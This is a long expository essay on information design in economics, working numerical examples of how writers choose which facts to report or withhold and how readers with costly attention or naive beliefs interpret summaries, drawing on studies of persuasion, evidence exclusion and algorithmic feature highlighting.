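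A reader's limited attention doesn't always leave her worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a writer can achieve with any rule, he can also achieve by recommending an action. A reader choosing between approving and holding therefore needs only two possible messages. In the release example, full disclosure and the writer-optimal rule can both use the same two messages, favourable and unfavourable, so the writer can't blame her limited attention for the favourable reports on unsafe releases. But a bare recommendation works only if she trusts the writer, and it doesn't help her with any other decision.

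The limit does matter when the reader has more options than there are messages. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) studies cases that lie along a scale. Suppose the severity of a fault is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The reader picks a staffing level to match it, and her loss is the square of the gap between the two. With no report, she picks 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average. If the only possible reports are "minor" and "serious", the best dividing point is 0.5, which cuts her average loss to 0.021. A dividing point of 0.8 would cut it only to 0.043.

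Lyu and colleagues prove that when more information always helps, the best rule cuts the scale into intervals. The intervals should be narrower where cases are common and where precision is worth more to the reader. In the staffing example, if the value of precision rises in proportion to severity, the best dividing line moves up to about 0.58, because the reader has more use for detail about serious faults. Different readers therefore need different groupings of the same record. Lyu and colleagues point out that a summary of a research report should look quite different for the head of engineering than for the chief executive.

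A writer with another aim would group the cases differently, even with the same number of messages. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) gives an example in which the reader is a seller who has to name a price. Of every 12 buyers, two would pay up to 1, one up to 2, two up to 3 and seven up to 4. An intermediary knows what each buyer would pay and can attach one of two labels to each buyer.

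Dughmi and colleagues prove that the labels that earn the seller the most always group neighbouring values together, as letter grades do. Here the best grouping puts the top seven buyers under one label and everyone else under the other. The seller charges the top group 4 and the rest 3, and earns 28 + 6 = 34.

An intermediary who wanted every buyer to get the item would instead move one of the top buyers in with the three lowest. The seller can then do no better than charge 1 under that label and 3 under the other. Everyone buys, and she earns 4 + 24 = 28, the same as she could earn without labels by charging everyone 4. The intermediary's aim may well be good, but the grouping doesn't increase the seller's earnings.

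A longer page may not help the reader either if the writer still chooses the rule for what goes on it. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) solve a family of problems in which a reader chooses between a safe default and several risky actions, and the writer wants the reader to take a risky action, no matter which. Suppose a machine has stopped for one of four equally likely reasons, and a repair firm reports to the manager. The right repair gains her 1, a wrong one loses her 4 and doing nothing is worth 0, so she orders a repair only if she is at least 80 per cent sure of the cause. The firm wants her to order a repair, no matter which.

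| Messages available | Chance of an order under the firm's best rule | Manager's gain under that rule | Manager's gain under the reader-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Three | 63% | 0 | 0.5 |

With two messages, the firm names one cause whenever it is the true one, and also names it falsely just often enough to leave the manager exactly 80 per cent sure of it. With a third message, the firm does the same for another cause and gets twice as many orders, but the manager still gains nothing. Their interests align only with four messages, because the firm can then get an order every time by naming the true cause.

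Writers can also benefit from having more room. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, consider a shop recommending products that look alike to the customer before the recommendation. With ten products and only two possible recommendations, the shop may get as little as a fifth of the payoff it would get with ten.

### Letting the reader set the rule

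A reader who can't change what the writer wants may still be able to change the writer's selection rule, by deciding in advance what will persuade her. The release reader could announce that she will approve a release only if the report makes it at least 75 per cent likely to be safe. The writer's best response would then be to give favourable reports to fewer unsafe releases.

| Chance of safety she demands | Releases approved | Decisions that are right |
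|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 33% | 97% |

With the higher bar, she still approves every safe release, because the writer gives each one a favourable report. But she has to stick to the bar. If the writer tests her with reports that indicate a release is 60 per cent likely to be safe, she would do better that time to give in and approve it. The bar therefore works best when something holds her to it, such as a written company policy.

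Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, let a listener set the rule when she can check only one of two facts. In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview only one of a candidate's two previous employers. Suppose the candidate's score in each job is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two scores are independent. The employer wants to hire him if the scores add up to at least 1. The candidate knows both scores and wants the job whatever they are.

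If she ignores what the candidate tells her, the best she can do is check the first job and hire at a score of 0.5 or above, which is wrong in 1 case in 4. If she lets him choose which job she checks and still hires at 0.5 or above, he picks the better one. She is again wrong in 1 case in 4, because she hires too many people with one good job and one terrible one.

So she should require a higher score. If she hires whenever the candidate can show a score of at least *z*, where *z* is 0.5 or more, she wrongly hires people who have such a score but a total below 1, with probability (1 − *z*)². She wrongly rejects people whose scores are both below *z* but total at least 1, with probability (2*z* − 1)² ÷ 2. Her total error rate is lowest when *z* is 2/3, where it is 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6.

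Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. Their argument starts from groups of three candidates. The first deserves the job, the second matches the first's score in the first job but is too weak in the second, and the third matches the first's score in the second job but is too weak in the first. Either of the others can say whatever the deserving candidate says, and will get through if the employer checks the job where the scores match. The employer must either turn the deserving candidate away or risk hiring one of the others, so the chances of a mistake on the three add up to at least 1, an average of at least one third per candidate. Glazer and Rubinstein show that half of all possible candidates can be sorted into separate groups like this, so the overall error rate is at least half of one third, or 1/6. In any problem with two facts and one check, the best rule is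 wrong at most a third of the time.

In this example, checking a job at random would bring the error rate back up to 1/4, but random checks help in other cases. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one of them. If each witness is equally likely to give any of three accounts, questioning one at random leads to the wrong decision 1 time in 6, compared with 2 times in 9 under the best rule that doesn't use chance. The random check helps because the lawyer has to describe both accounts before knowing which witness the judge will question.

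*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) models a speaker who chooses which true facts to show a listener. Each of five facts is equally likely to support his case or not, and the listener should agree if at least three do, but he can show her only two. If any two supporting facts persuade her, she is wrong in the 10 cases out of 32 where exactly two facts support him. She can do better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and agreeing only if he shows her two supporting facts from the same group. When three or more facts support him, at least two must be in the same group, so he can always persuade her when she should agree. When exactly two support him, he succeeds only if both are in the same group, so she is wrong in only 4 cases out of 32.

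The employer would keep to her bar even without committing to it in advance. If the candidate always shows his better score, a shown score of 0.6 means the other is somewhere between 0 and 0.6. The chance that the total reaches 1 is then only one in three, so she would rather turn him down. That chance exceeds one half exactly when the shown score exceeds 2/3. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, whenever there are finitely many cases, the best rule in both of their models is also one that a sophisticated reader could follow without committing to it in advance.

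A writer who shared the reader's aims would still serve her better than any of these rules. He would recommend the candidate only when the candidate deserved the job, so she would never make the wrong hiring decision.

### What the standard asks of a writer who cannot commit

Most people who write summaries have never published a selection rule, and the reader sees only the page. If the release writer could not commit to a rule, he would be tempted to give every unsafe release a favourable report. The reader would expect this, ignore the reports and hold every release, so the writer would get no approvals. Commitment therefore helps the writer as well as the reader, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would serve the writer better.

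Some writers can commit to their criteria in advance. Medical researchers register a trial's design before they enrol patients, and schools fix a grading scheme before the exams. The law also binds some writers. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused.

A writer with a single record and no published rule can still apply the standard by working out what page the rule that best serves the reader would produce for that record, and writing that page. But he can't prove to the reader that he did so. Publishing the rule in advance would help her interpret the page, but it wouldn't make the rule a good one for her. The release writer announced his rule and followed it, and the reader gained nothing from it.

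### What the frequency of favourable reports reveals

A reader can learn more about the rule behind the reports from a long run of them than from a single one. If the release reader knows that 30 per cent of releases are safe, she should expect 30 per cent of reports to be favourable under full disclosure and 60 per cent under the writer-optimal rule, or about 15 and 30 in a run of 50. If she treats 23 or more favourable reports as evidence of the writer-optimal rule, she will mistake one rule for the other less than 2 per cent of the time, provided the releases are independent of one another. The test depends on her knowing how many releases are safe. If the true figure might be 60 per cent, 30 favourable reports could also result from full disclosure.

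The right number of favourable reports can also go to the wrong releases. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, describe a used-car seller who rates his own cars. As in the release example, 30 of every 100 cars are good and the rule passes 60. But if a car doesn't sell, this seller would rather be left with a good one than a bad one. He can fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones, and a buyer who sees only the pass rate won't notice. Lin and Liu prove that no rating can usefully inform the buyer in this case. A school that rates its students for employers has no reason to make this swap if it gains more from placing a good student than a weak one.

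The release writer is in between because he gains the same from any approval, so he has no reason to swap safe releases for unsafe ones. Lin and Liu show that such a writer can credibly follow any rule as long as the reader can see how often each message appears. That includes full disclosure, but also the rule that is best for the writer.

Tracking how often each message is sent can even make the writer-optimal rule easier to sustain. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, studies a writer who reports repeatedly without learning what the reader does. The reader sets a quota for each message over a long block of reports. Once the writer has used up the favourable ones, the reader treats any further favourable report as unfavourable. Jain proves that a writer who only wants approvals can then do as well in the long run as with full commitment. The result allows the reader small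 departures from her best response, such as refusing a report only because the quota has run out. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos used a stricter definition of equilibrium and found that repetition doesn't help such a writer. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows another way to reach the same payoff, which requires the reader to have some action that punishes the writer.

The size of the quota therefore matters. A quota of 60 favourable reports in every 100 supports the rule that gives her nothing, while a quota of 30 allows full disclosure. Even with a quota of 30, a writer who only wants approvals has no particular reason to give the favourable reports to the safe releases. He also needs a small stake in getting the reports right, as the school has.

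If the reader later finds out which releases were safe, she has a better test of the writer's rule than the frequency of favourable reports. Half of the releases she approved will turn out to be unsafe under the writer-optimal rule, and none will under full disclosure. She can also raise the probability of safety she requires for approval from 50 to 75 per cent. If the writer knows about the change and follows the writer-optimal rule, the share of favourable reports will fall from 60 to 40 per cent. Under full disclosure, it will stay at 30 per cent.

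## Can a writer who wants only good decisions have reason to leave facts out?

A writer who cares only about good decisions can have reason to leave facts out, because reading takes effort and readers choose how much effort to make. The writer may want a reader to work harder than the reader wants to, and leaving something out can bring that about. If a reader could take in the whole record without effort, full disclosure would be the best rule.

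### Keeping evidence from a jury

Judges in the United States may keep relevant evidence from a jury if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The usual defence is that jurors would draw the wrong conclusions from it. *Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* argues that evidence can also mislead when the party presenting it privately knows much more than the evidence shows at face value. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) shows that excluding evidence can improve verdicts even if jurors reason perfectly, as long as examining evidence takes effort.

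In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Before examining any evidence, she considers every speed from 0 to 100 equally likely. A wrong verdict carries a penalty of 100. Examining an easy item of evidence would take effort worth 5 and show whether the speed was 20 or less. Examining a hard item would take effort worth 35 and show whether the speed was between 10 and 50.

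| Evidence the juror examines | Chance of a wrong verdict | Her payoff, counting effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −50 |
| Easy item | 30% | −35 |
| Hard item | 10% | −45 |
| Both | 0% | −40 |

If the judge admits both items, she examines only the easy one. If she excludes the easy one, she examines the hard one, and her chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30 to 10 per cent. The extra effort also leaves her 10 worse off.

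Better evidence can lead to worse verdicts. If the easy item showed only whether the speed was 10 or less, it would be too weak to rely on alone, so the juror would examine both items and never be wrong. Lester and colleagues conclude by the same reasoning that a jury better at interpreting evidence may reach less accurate verdicts.

The example assumes that the juror chooses in advance what to examine. If she could decide whether to examine the hard item after seeing the easy one, she would examine it whenever the easy one didn't settle the matter. Stopping there would leave her wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, while examining the hard item would take effort worth 35 and remove all doubt. The judge would then have no reason to exclude anything. But if the hard item took effort worth 38, the juror would stop after the easy one, and exclusion would help again.

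In that case, changing the order would work better than leaving an item out, provided she had to get through the hard item to reach the easy one. She would start, because she would lose at most 43 by examining both, compared with an average of 50 by guessing. Whenever the hard item left any doubt, she would give up another 5 to remove it, so she would never be wrong. If she can skip ahead, though, the order makes no difference.

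Lester and colleagues also prove that leaving facts out can't help when each fact makes the others more useful, unless examining one makes another harder to examine. For the bank reviewer who would lose 150 on a faulty update, the pass count alone is worth 1.8 and the heavy-load result alone 2.1, but together they are worth 4.995. Because this is more than the sum of their separate values, a writer who wants her to decide well has no reason to leave either out.

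For the payment reviewer, who would lose 40, the pass count alone is worth 1.75 and the heavy-load result alone is worth 1.5, but together they are worth only 1.975 because each partly replaces the other. Suppose reading the heavy-load result takes effort worth 0.1, and reading the pass count takes 0.6 because she has to check which tests are out of date. She would read only the heavy-load result. If the writer hid it, she would read the pass count instead. Her decisions would then be worth 0.25 more, but she would be 0.25 worse off after subtracting her effort.

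### When a reader takes in everything she is shown

Economists call this kind of withholding attention management. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) work out the best way to do it in a model of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The correct answer to each question, θ, is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any answer *a* from −1 to 1 and loses (*a* − θ)².

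The teacher chooses a rule for what to reveal about each question, and the student knows the rule. She then decides how much of the revealed information to take in. Her effort is κ‖ν − μ‖², where μ and ν are her lists of probabilities for the three answers before and after she takes it in, and ‖ν − μ‖² is the sum of the squared changes in those probabilities. A higher κ means that the same change in beliefs takes more effort. The teacher wants to minimise the average exam loss, while the student wants to minimise the exam loss plus her effort.

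To see whether she will attend to everything, put the teacher's messages in order of the answers they lead to. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, for a rule without redundant messages, she attends fully exactly when every pair of neighbouring messages meets this condition:

|*a*′ − *a*| ≥ √κ · ‖ν′ − ν‖

The left side is how much her answer changes from one message to the other. The right side is how far her beliefs move, scaled by the effort that attention takes. If the change in her answer is too small, she saves effort by treating the two messages as the same.

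Suppose the teacher reveals everything. Moving from certainty in "uncertain" to certainty in "true" changes the learner's answer by 1 and her beliefs by √2, so telling them apart is worthwhile only if κ is at most 0.5. Moving from "false" to "true" changes her beliefs by the same amount but her answer by 2, so telling those apart is worthwhile up to a κ of 2. When κ is between 0.5 and 2, she'll learn to tell "true" from "false" but won't bother to tell either from "uncertain".

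Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.6. When the student is given everything, she treats half the uncertain questions as if they leaned towards true and half as if they leaned towards false. She answers 2/3 to half of all questions and −2/3 to the rest, and her average loss is 0.222.

The teacher can do better by presenting 6.7 per cent of the true and false answers as uncertain. When the teacher says "uncertain", there is now an 88 per cent chance that the answer is uncertain. The distance between the student's beliefs after hearing "true" and after hearing "uncertain" falls from 1.41 to 1.29, while her answers in the two cases still differ by 1. Multiplying 1.29 by √0.6 gives about 1, so full attention is just worthwhile. She gets everything right except the questions whose true or false answers the teacher presented as uncertain, and her average loss falls to 0.045.

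The best rule changes as attention becomes more costly:

| Cost of attention, κ | Best rule for the exam score | Loss under that rule | Loss if the teacher reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Reveal everything | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Present 6.7% of true and false answers as uncertain | 0.045 | 0.222 |
| 1 | Present every uncertain answer as true | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 1.8 | Present 79% of uncertain answers as true and 21% as false | 0.205 | 0.222 |
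| Above 2 | None, because she ignores everything | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Playing down extreme answers causes rare but large mistakes. At higher costs, the teacher would have to do this so often that exaggerating the uncertain answers becomes better, because it causes more mistakes but smaller ones. The teacher could exaggerate without saying anything false by showing only the evidence on one side of an uncertain question. The teacher could also play down a settled question by omitting the fact that settles it.

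This requires the teacher to know κ. If the teacher designs the lesson for κ = 0.6 and the true value is 0.7, full attention is no longer worth the student's effort. The student then doesn't fully distinguish the messages, and her average loss is 0.28, higher than if the teacher had revealed everything.

### Why two possible answers are different

If the only possible answers were true and false, the teacher should always reveal everything. Learning could then only shift probability between those two answers, and equal shifts would change the student's answer equally, so either all of the information would be worth her effort or none would. With a third answer, she can learn about two issues, which way a question leans and whether it is settled, and the teacher may want to divide her attention between them differently than she would. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention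 Management* that full disclosure is best in every decision problem if there is only one issue, but not in every problem if there are more.

Excluding evidence helped the juror, even though her question also had two possible answers, because her evidence came in fixed pieces that each took separate effort to examine. The student, by contrast, can take in any part of what the teacher offers, and her effort depends only on how far her beliefs move. The payment reviewer's question also has two answers, since an update is either faulty or sound, but she reads separate test results, so her position is closer to the juror's.

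### When the effort goes into understanding the message

In Bloedel and Segal (2021), *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, the reader's effort goes into working out what the writer's message says, whereas the student's goes into learning the answers. The reader decides whether to take an action that could make or lose her money, and the writer cares only about that gain or loss. Her effort is proportional to the amount of information, in bits, that she takes in about the message, and she always has some chance of misreading it.

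Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, an earlier presentation of this work, ask whether to give a boss all the details or an executive summary. The best approach is to give exact details when little is at stake and a plain recommendation when more is at stake. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, explains that this makes the reader pay closer attention to cases with moderate stakes. The reader gets the same message in those cases as in the ones where a mistake would do the most harm, so the message is worth reading carefully.

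When attention took no effort, a bare recommendation could achieve anything that another rule could. That no longer holds, because the reader would sometimes ignore the recommendation. The writer also has to commit to the rule in advance. Otherwise, even though he wants her to choose well, he would be tempted to exaggerate the stakes every time to make her read carefully, and she would come to believe him only about which action was better.

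The argument for withholding facts does not apply if the reader will give the record a fixed amount of attention whatever it contains, like a reviewer who will read for exactly five minutes. Bloedel and Segal show that full disclosure is then always best, because she and the writer no longer disagree about how much effort she should make. But their proof assumes that she can pick out the most useful parts of the record without effort, which nobody can do with several hundred pages of test results. She still needs the writer to put the useful facts first, although he has no reason to leave out the rest.

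The effort that attention takes can have the opposite effect on a writer who wants the reader to take a particular action. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, studies rules that reveal low values and group high ones together. Under these rules, such a writer reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, because he has to give the reader a reason to look.

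### Leaving space empty

Sometimes the person designing the page wants an accurate decision but can't make others release their facts. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study a panel that divides space between two advocates who want to push an estimate in opposite directions. Each advocate chooses which of its findings to release, and the reader averages whatever appears.

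Suppose a fifth of all findings are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate releases only 9s and the other only 4s. If each can fill half the page with the findings it likes, the reader sees an average of 6.5. Cao and Sun instead give every finding its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds that finding. The first advocate then fills a fifth of its slots and the second fills four fifths. With many findings, about 20 per cent of those on the page are 9s and 80 per cent are 4s, so the average is about 5.

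"Attention" in this model means space on the page and doesn't include the reader's effort. The rule gives no reason to hide a finding that its owner is willing to release. But in the model, a half-empty page can lead to a better decision than a full one if interested parties would choose what fills the gaps. The reader still loses some precision compared with seeing every finding.

### Two meanings of "reader-optimal"

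When attention is costly, the rule that is best for the reader depends on whether her effort counts. For the student with a κ of 0.6, the two ways of counting give opposite answers:

| Rule | Exam loss | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.356 |
| Play down 6.7% of true and false answers | 0.045 | 0.351 | 0.396 |

The second rule is better for her exam score, but she would be better off overall with the first.

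If the reader's effort counts, no rule in this model can do better than full disclosure. She could learn whatever a shorter page would tell her from the full record, with the same effort, and ignore the rest. The same is true in Bloedel and Segal's model, because noise the writer adds to a message only makes it harder to read.

This argument depends on the assumption that ignoring a fact takes no time or effort, but on NASA's screens every extra line could delay the engineer's response. It also depends on the reader using what she learns without mistakes. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) studies a reader who sometimes picks the worse option, and is more likely to do so when the difference between the options looks small. Telling her more can then lower her expected payoff.

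For example, suppose an option would lose the reader either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and she takes an option that looks *x* worse than the alternative with probability 1/(1 + *e*ˣ). If she knows only that the option is bad, she expects it to lose her 5 and almost never takes it, so her average loss is 0.03. If she knows the exact figure, she takes the option 27 per cent of the time when the loss is 1, and her average loss rises to 0.14.

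Grouping cases can also help a reader who has to learn from experience what the writer's messages mean. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, find that a writer with exactly the same aims as this reader may still merge a rare case with a common one. Suppose the reader has seen 20 past reports, and one type of fault occurs in 1 per cent of releases. If that fault has its own label, there is an 82 per cent chance that she has never seen it, in which case she falls back on her usual action. If the remedy for a more common fault works almost as well, the writer serves her better by using the common fault's label, which she knows. Here, as in the case where she makes mistakes, leaving out detail can help her without requiring more effort from her.

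### Is it paternalism?

The student could fairly object that the teacher made her work harder than she wanted to, when it was up to her how much to care about her score. She would have preferred to get the full lesson and skim it. Lipnowski and colleagues accept this description and list "paternalistic information design" among their keywords.

Lester and colleagues reply that a judge who excludes evidence isn't being paternalistic, because he isn't protecting jurors from themselves. A correct verdict matters to the people in the case and to the public, and they consider the effort of a few jurors negligible by comparison. They see the judge as more like an employer trying to get better work from an employee.

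That reply is convincing when other people bear the consequences of the decision. If the payment reviewer approves a faulty update, customers pay twice, and careful reading is part of her job. The reply doesn't help a doctor who withholds facts from a patient choosing an operation, because the patient both does the reading and lives with the outcome. Lipnowski and colleagues mention doctors as an example of a writer who cares only about the decision, and the charge of paternalism is hardest to answer in that case.

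The charge is more serious because withholding works only if the reader can't get the missing facts. If the juror could ask for the easy item, she would examine it and skip the hard one. Horvitz and Barry advise showing the smallest useful set of facts and letting the user ask for more, which would defeat the purpose of withholding. A doctor who managed a patient's attention this way would have to refuse to answer some of the patient's questions.

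A defender could say that people are poor judges of how much attention a decision deserves, and there is some evidence for this. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2020) offered people the chance to pay for help that made a task less demanding. People paid more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood their own attention correctly. So a reader's choice to skim isn't always a good guide to her interests.

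But this finding supports making the record easier to read more than it supports hiding parts of it. If clearer material lowered the student's κ from 0.6 to just under 0.5, she would attend to everything and make no mistakes. Her total loss, including effort, would be about 0.33, compared with 0.356 when she skims the full lesson and 0.396 when the teacher withholds part of it. Explaining the stakes could also help. The juror would examine both items if her loss from a wrong verdict were 117 instead of 100, so an honest account of what the verdict means for the defendant might remove the need to exclude evidence.

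## What changes if the reader does not ask why these facts were chosen?

The release reader and the student whose teacher played down some of the answers both knew the selection rule. Most people who read a summary see only the summary, not the rule behind it, and many never ask why those facts were chosen.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study how much it matters whether the reader asks why the facts were chosen when the writer and the reader want the same thing. In their model, an algorithm has access to every feature of a case, such as a job application, and shows a person at most *k* of them. She then chooses an action, and both she and the algorithm's designer want to minimize her loss from it.

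Let *x* be the full list of features, *I* the set that the algorithm shows, *x*(*I*) their values and σ the selection rule. Two kinds of reader form different beliefs about the features they can't see:

- A *naive* reader believes P(*x* | *x*(*I*)), the probability of each possible record given the values on the page.
- A *sophisticated* reader believes P(*x* | *x*(*I*), σ(*x*) = *I*), which also takes into account that the rule selected this set.

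Both readers know how common each kind of case is, but only the sophisticated reader needs to know the rule. This difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the payment reviewer's page has one line, reporting the good pass count.

| How she reads the line | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| At face value | 5% |
| Knowing that the writer reports double charges whenever they occur, and otherwise the pass count | 2% |
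| Knowing that the writer reports the heavy-load result only when it is good, and otherwise the pass count | 24% |

She should approve the update in the first two cases and hold it in the last.

### Rules that work as a code

The best rule for one kind of reader can be very bad for the other. Suppose the record contains two numbers, minor faults (0 or 1) and double charges (0 or 9), and all four combinations are equally likely. The page has room for only one number, but the reader has to estimate both, and her loss is the sum of her squared errors. The algorithm shows the number of minor faults if the sum of the two numbers is odd, and the number of double charges if it is even.

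| Minor faults | Double charges | What the page says | Naive estimate of the other number | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 double charges | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 minor fault | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 minor faults | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 double charges | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A sophisticated reader who sees "1 minor fault" knows that the total is odd, so there can't be any double charges. She works out the missing number every time and loses nothing. The naive reader loses 10.25 on average. If the algorithm always showed the double charges, either reader would lose only 0.25.

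Guo and Spiess define the *price of complexity* as the naive reader's extra loss from a rule designed for sophisticated readers. Here it is 10.25 − 0.25 = 10. It would be 1,225 if the double charges could be 0 or 99, and it has no upper limit.

The rule is in effect a private code, and a reader who half knows it does worse than one who doesn't know it at all. A reader who thought that minor faults meant an even total would get the missing number wrong every time and lose 41 on average, four times as much as the naive reader.

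The *price of simplicity* is the sophisticated reader's extra loss from an algorithm designed for naive readers. Suppose the two numbers are failed logins and double charges, and each can be 0 or 9. An algorithm could show the failed logins when the numbers match and the double charges when they differ, and a sophisticated reader would again work out both. An algorithm designed for naive readers might always show the failed logins, so the sophisticated reader would learn nothing about the double charges and lose 20.25. This price also has no upper limit.

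In that example the naive reader also loses 20.25 whichever number she sees, so the code would not harm her. But if the number of failed logins could be 0 or 10, she would lose 20.25 if she always saw the logins and 22.6 under the code. The sophisticated reader would still lose 20.25 under the plain rule and nothing under the code.

The gap is smaller in less contrived cases. One such case has two independent quantities that follow the same bell curve with a variance of 1. The best rule for a naive reader shows whichever quantity is further from its average, and under that rule naive and sophisticated readers both lose about 0.36. Guo and Spiess used a numerical search to find a more complicated rule that cuts the sophisticated reader's loss to about 0.28. They also prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is computationally intractable in general.

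### Showing what is unusual

The best rule for a naive reader is easy to derive when the facts are independent. Suppose each fact is either true or false, and fact *i* is true in a share *p*ᵢ of all cases. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if it is true in this case and 0 if it isn't. Her error is zero for a fact she sees. For a missing fact, her best estimate is *p*ᵢ and her squared error is (*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)². Because the facts are independent, seeing one doesn't change her estimates of the others, so her total loss is the sum of these squared errors over the missing facts. The algorithm minimises this loss by showing the *k* facts with the largest gap between *x*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ, which are the facts that would surprise her most.

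| Fact about the update | Share of updates where it is true | This update | Loss if the page omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It changes the database | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| It charges twice under heavy load | 15% | Yes | 0.72 |
| It needs a restart | 10% | No | 0.01 |

If the page has room for one fact, it should be the double charges.

A company that shows the same field for every update has to choose it before knowing the results, so it should choose the fact whose omission would cause the largest average loss. That loss is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which is highest for facts that are true about half the time, so the company would always report whether the update changes the database. The naive reader would lose 0.22 on average, compared with 0.10 under the surprise rule.

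A sophisticated reader would lose only 0.07 under the surprise rule. When she reads the line about the database, she can infer that the update doesn't charge twice or need a restart, because either fact would have appeared there instead.

Unlike the codes, the surprise rule helps both readers, and it can help them a lot. Suppose there is a very long list of independent checks, each fails one time in ten, and the page has room for a tenth of them. Guo and Spiess's formulas give an average loss per check of 0.081 if the page always covers the same checks. If the page lists the failures instead, the naive reader's loss falls to 0.009, because she still thinks each unlisted check has a 10 per cent chance of having failed. The sophisticated reader knows that the unlisted checks passed, so her loss is zero.

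Surprise is different from relevance, however. The calculation gives every fact the same importance, so a rare but trivial fact would displace a common one that matters. Guo and Spiess defend the calculation for a writer who doesn't know how the reader will use the facts. If the reader's payoff depends on a weighted sum of the facts, and the writer wants to guard against the worst possible weights, squared error is the right loss to minimise. A writer who knows what decision the reader faces can use the value of revealing instead.

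### When a true fact makes a naive reader's estimate worse

When facts are related, the best page for a naive reader may have fewer facts than it has room for. Suppose an update can have a database fault, a login fault, or neither, but never both, and these three possibilities are equally likely. This update has neither, and the page has room for one line.

If the line reads "no database fault", the naive reader raises her estimated chance of a login fault from one third to one half, and her loss is 0.25. With an empty page, she would give each fault a one-in-three chance and lose 2 × 1/9, or 0.22. The line is true, but it makes her worry more about a fault that isn't there. So the best rule is to report a fault if there is one and otherwise show nothing. A sophisticated reader who knew this rule would correctly take an empty page to mean the update has no fault.

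This depends on the page being too short for both facts. If the page had two lines, the algorithm could report that both faults are absent, and the naive reader would have nothing left to guess. The same is true whenever the loss depends only on facts the algorithm could show. For this kind of reader, a selection can do better than the full record only if the algorithm has information that it can't put on the page.

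### A test on 1,521 homes

Guo and Spiess tried their rules on survey data about 1,521 owner-occupied homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Each home had 44 characteristics, including its size, its number of bathrooms and the market value its owner reported. A simulated naive reader saw some of these, but never the value, and estimated the rest. Half of the loss came from errors about the value and half from errors about everything else. The loss was scaled so that an empty page scores 1.

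| Characteristics shown | Same ones for every home | Surprise rule | Chosen for each home to cut the loss most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.929 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.632 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| All 43 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

Choosing one characteristic for each home worked almost as well as showing the same ten for every home. The surprise rule did worse than the fixed list at every length because it doesn't account for connections between characteristics, such as a home's size and its number of rooms.

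Ten well-chosen characteristics gave a lower loss than all 43. Guo and Spiess attribute this to the noise that weakly related characteristics add to the reader's estimate. But the algorithm in the last column calculates the loss using each home's actual value, which the reader never sees. For a home worth more than its characteristics suggest, the algorithm can show the large lot and leave out the single bathroom, which moves her estimate closer to the actual value.

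An algorithm could do this only if it had access to the home's value, and a property website with that information could simply show the value. Under the exercise's statistical model, a reader who sees all 43 characteristics already makes the best estimate they allow, so an algorithm that selects facts using only those characteristics could not average less than 0.236. The fixed list of ten averages 0.385, so the algorithm could improve on it by at most the difference between the two.

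The exercise involved no human subjects. Its reader is a formula that uses the average of every characteristic and how each pair varies together, information no house buyer has. The exercise can't show how buyers would fill in the gaps or whether they would choose better homes. Buyers also compare homes with one another, which is harder when each listing reports different things, and the loss doesn't measure that difficulty.

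Guo and Spiess also simulated a sophisticated reader, who considers why the facts were chosen. On artificial homes generated from their statistical model, with three characteristics chosen for each home, her loss was 0.229, lower than the naive reader's 0.271. On the real homes, her loss was slightly higher than the naive reader's, at 0.264 compared with 0.249. Guo and Spiess attribute this to the model's poor fit to the real homes, since her reasoning about the selection depended on the model.

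### Do people draw conclusions from what is missing?

In theory, a self-interested writer who can prove what he knows can't hide anything from sophisticated readers. Suppose restaurants can choose whether to post their hygiene grades. Those with the best grade will post it. Customers then assume that any restaurant without a posted grade has a lower one, so those with the second-best grade post theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only restaurants with the worst grade have any reason not to post it.

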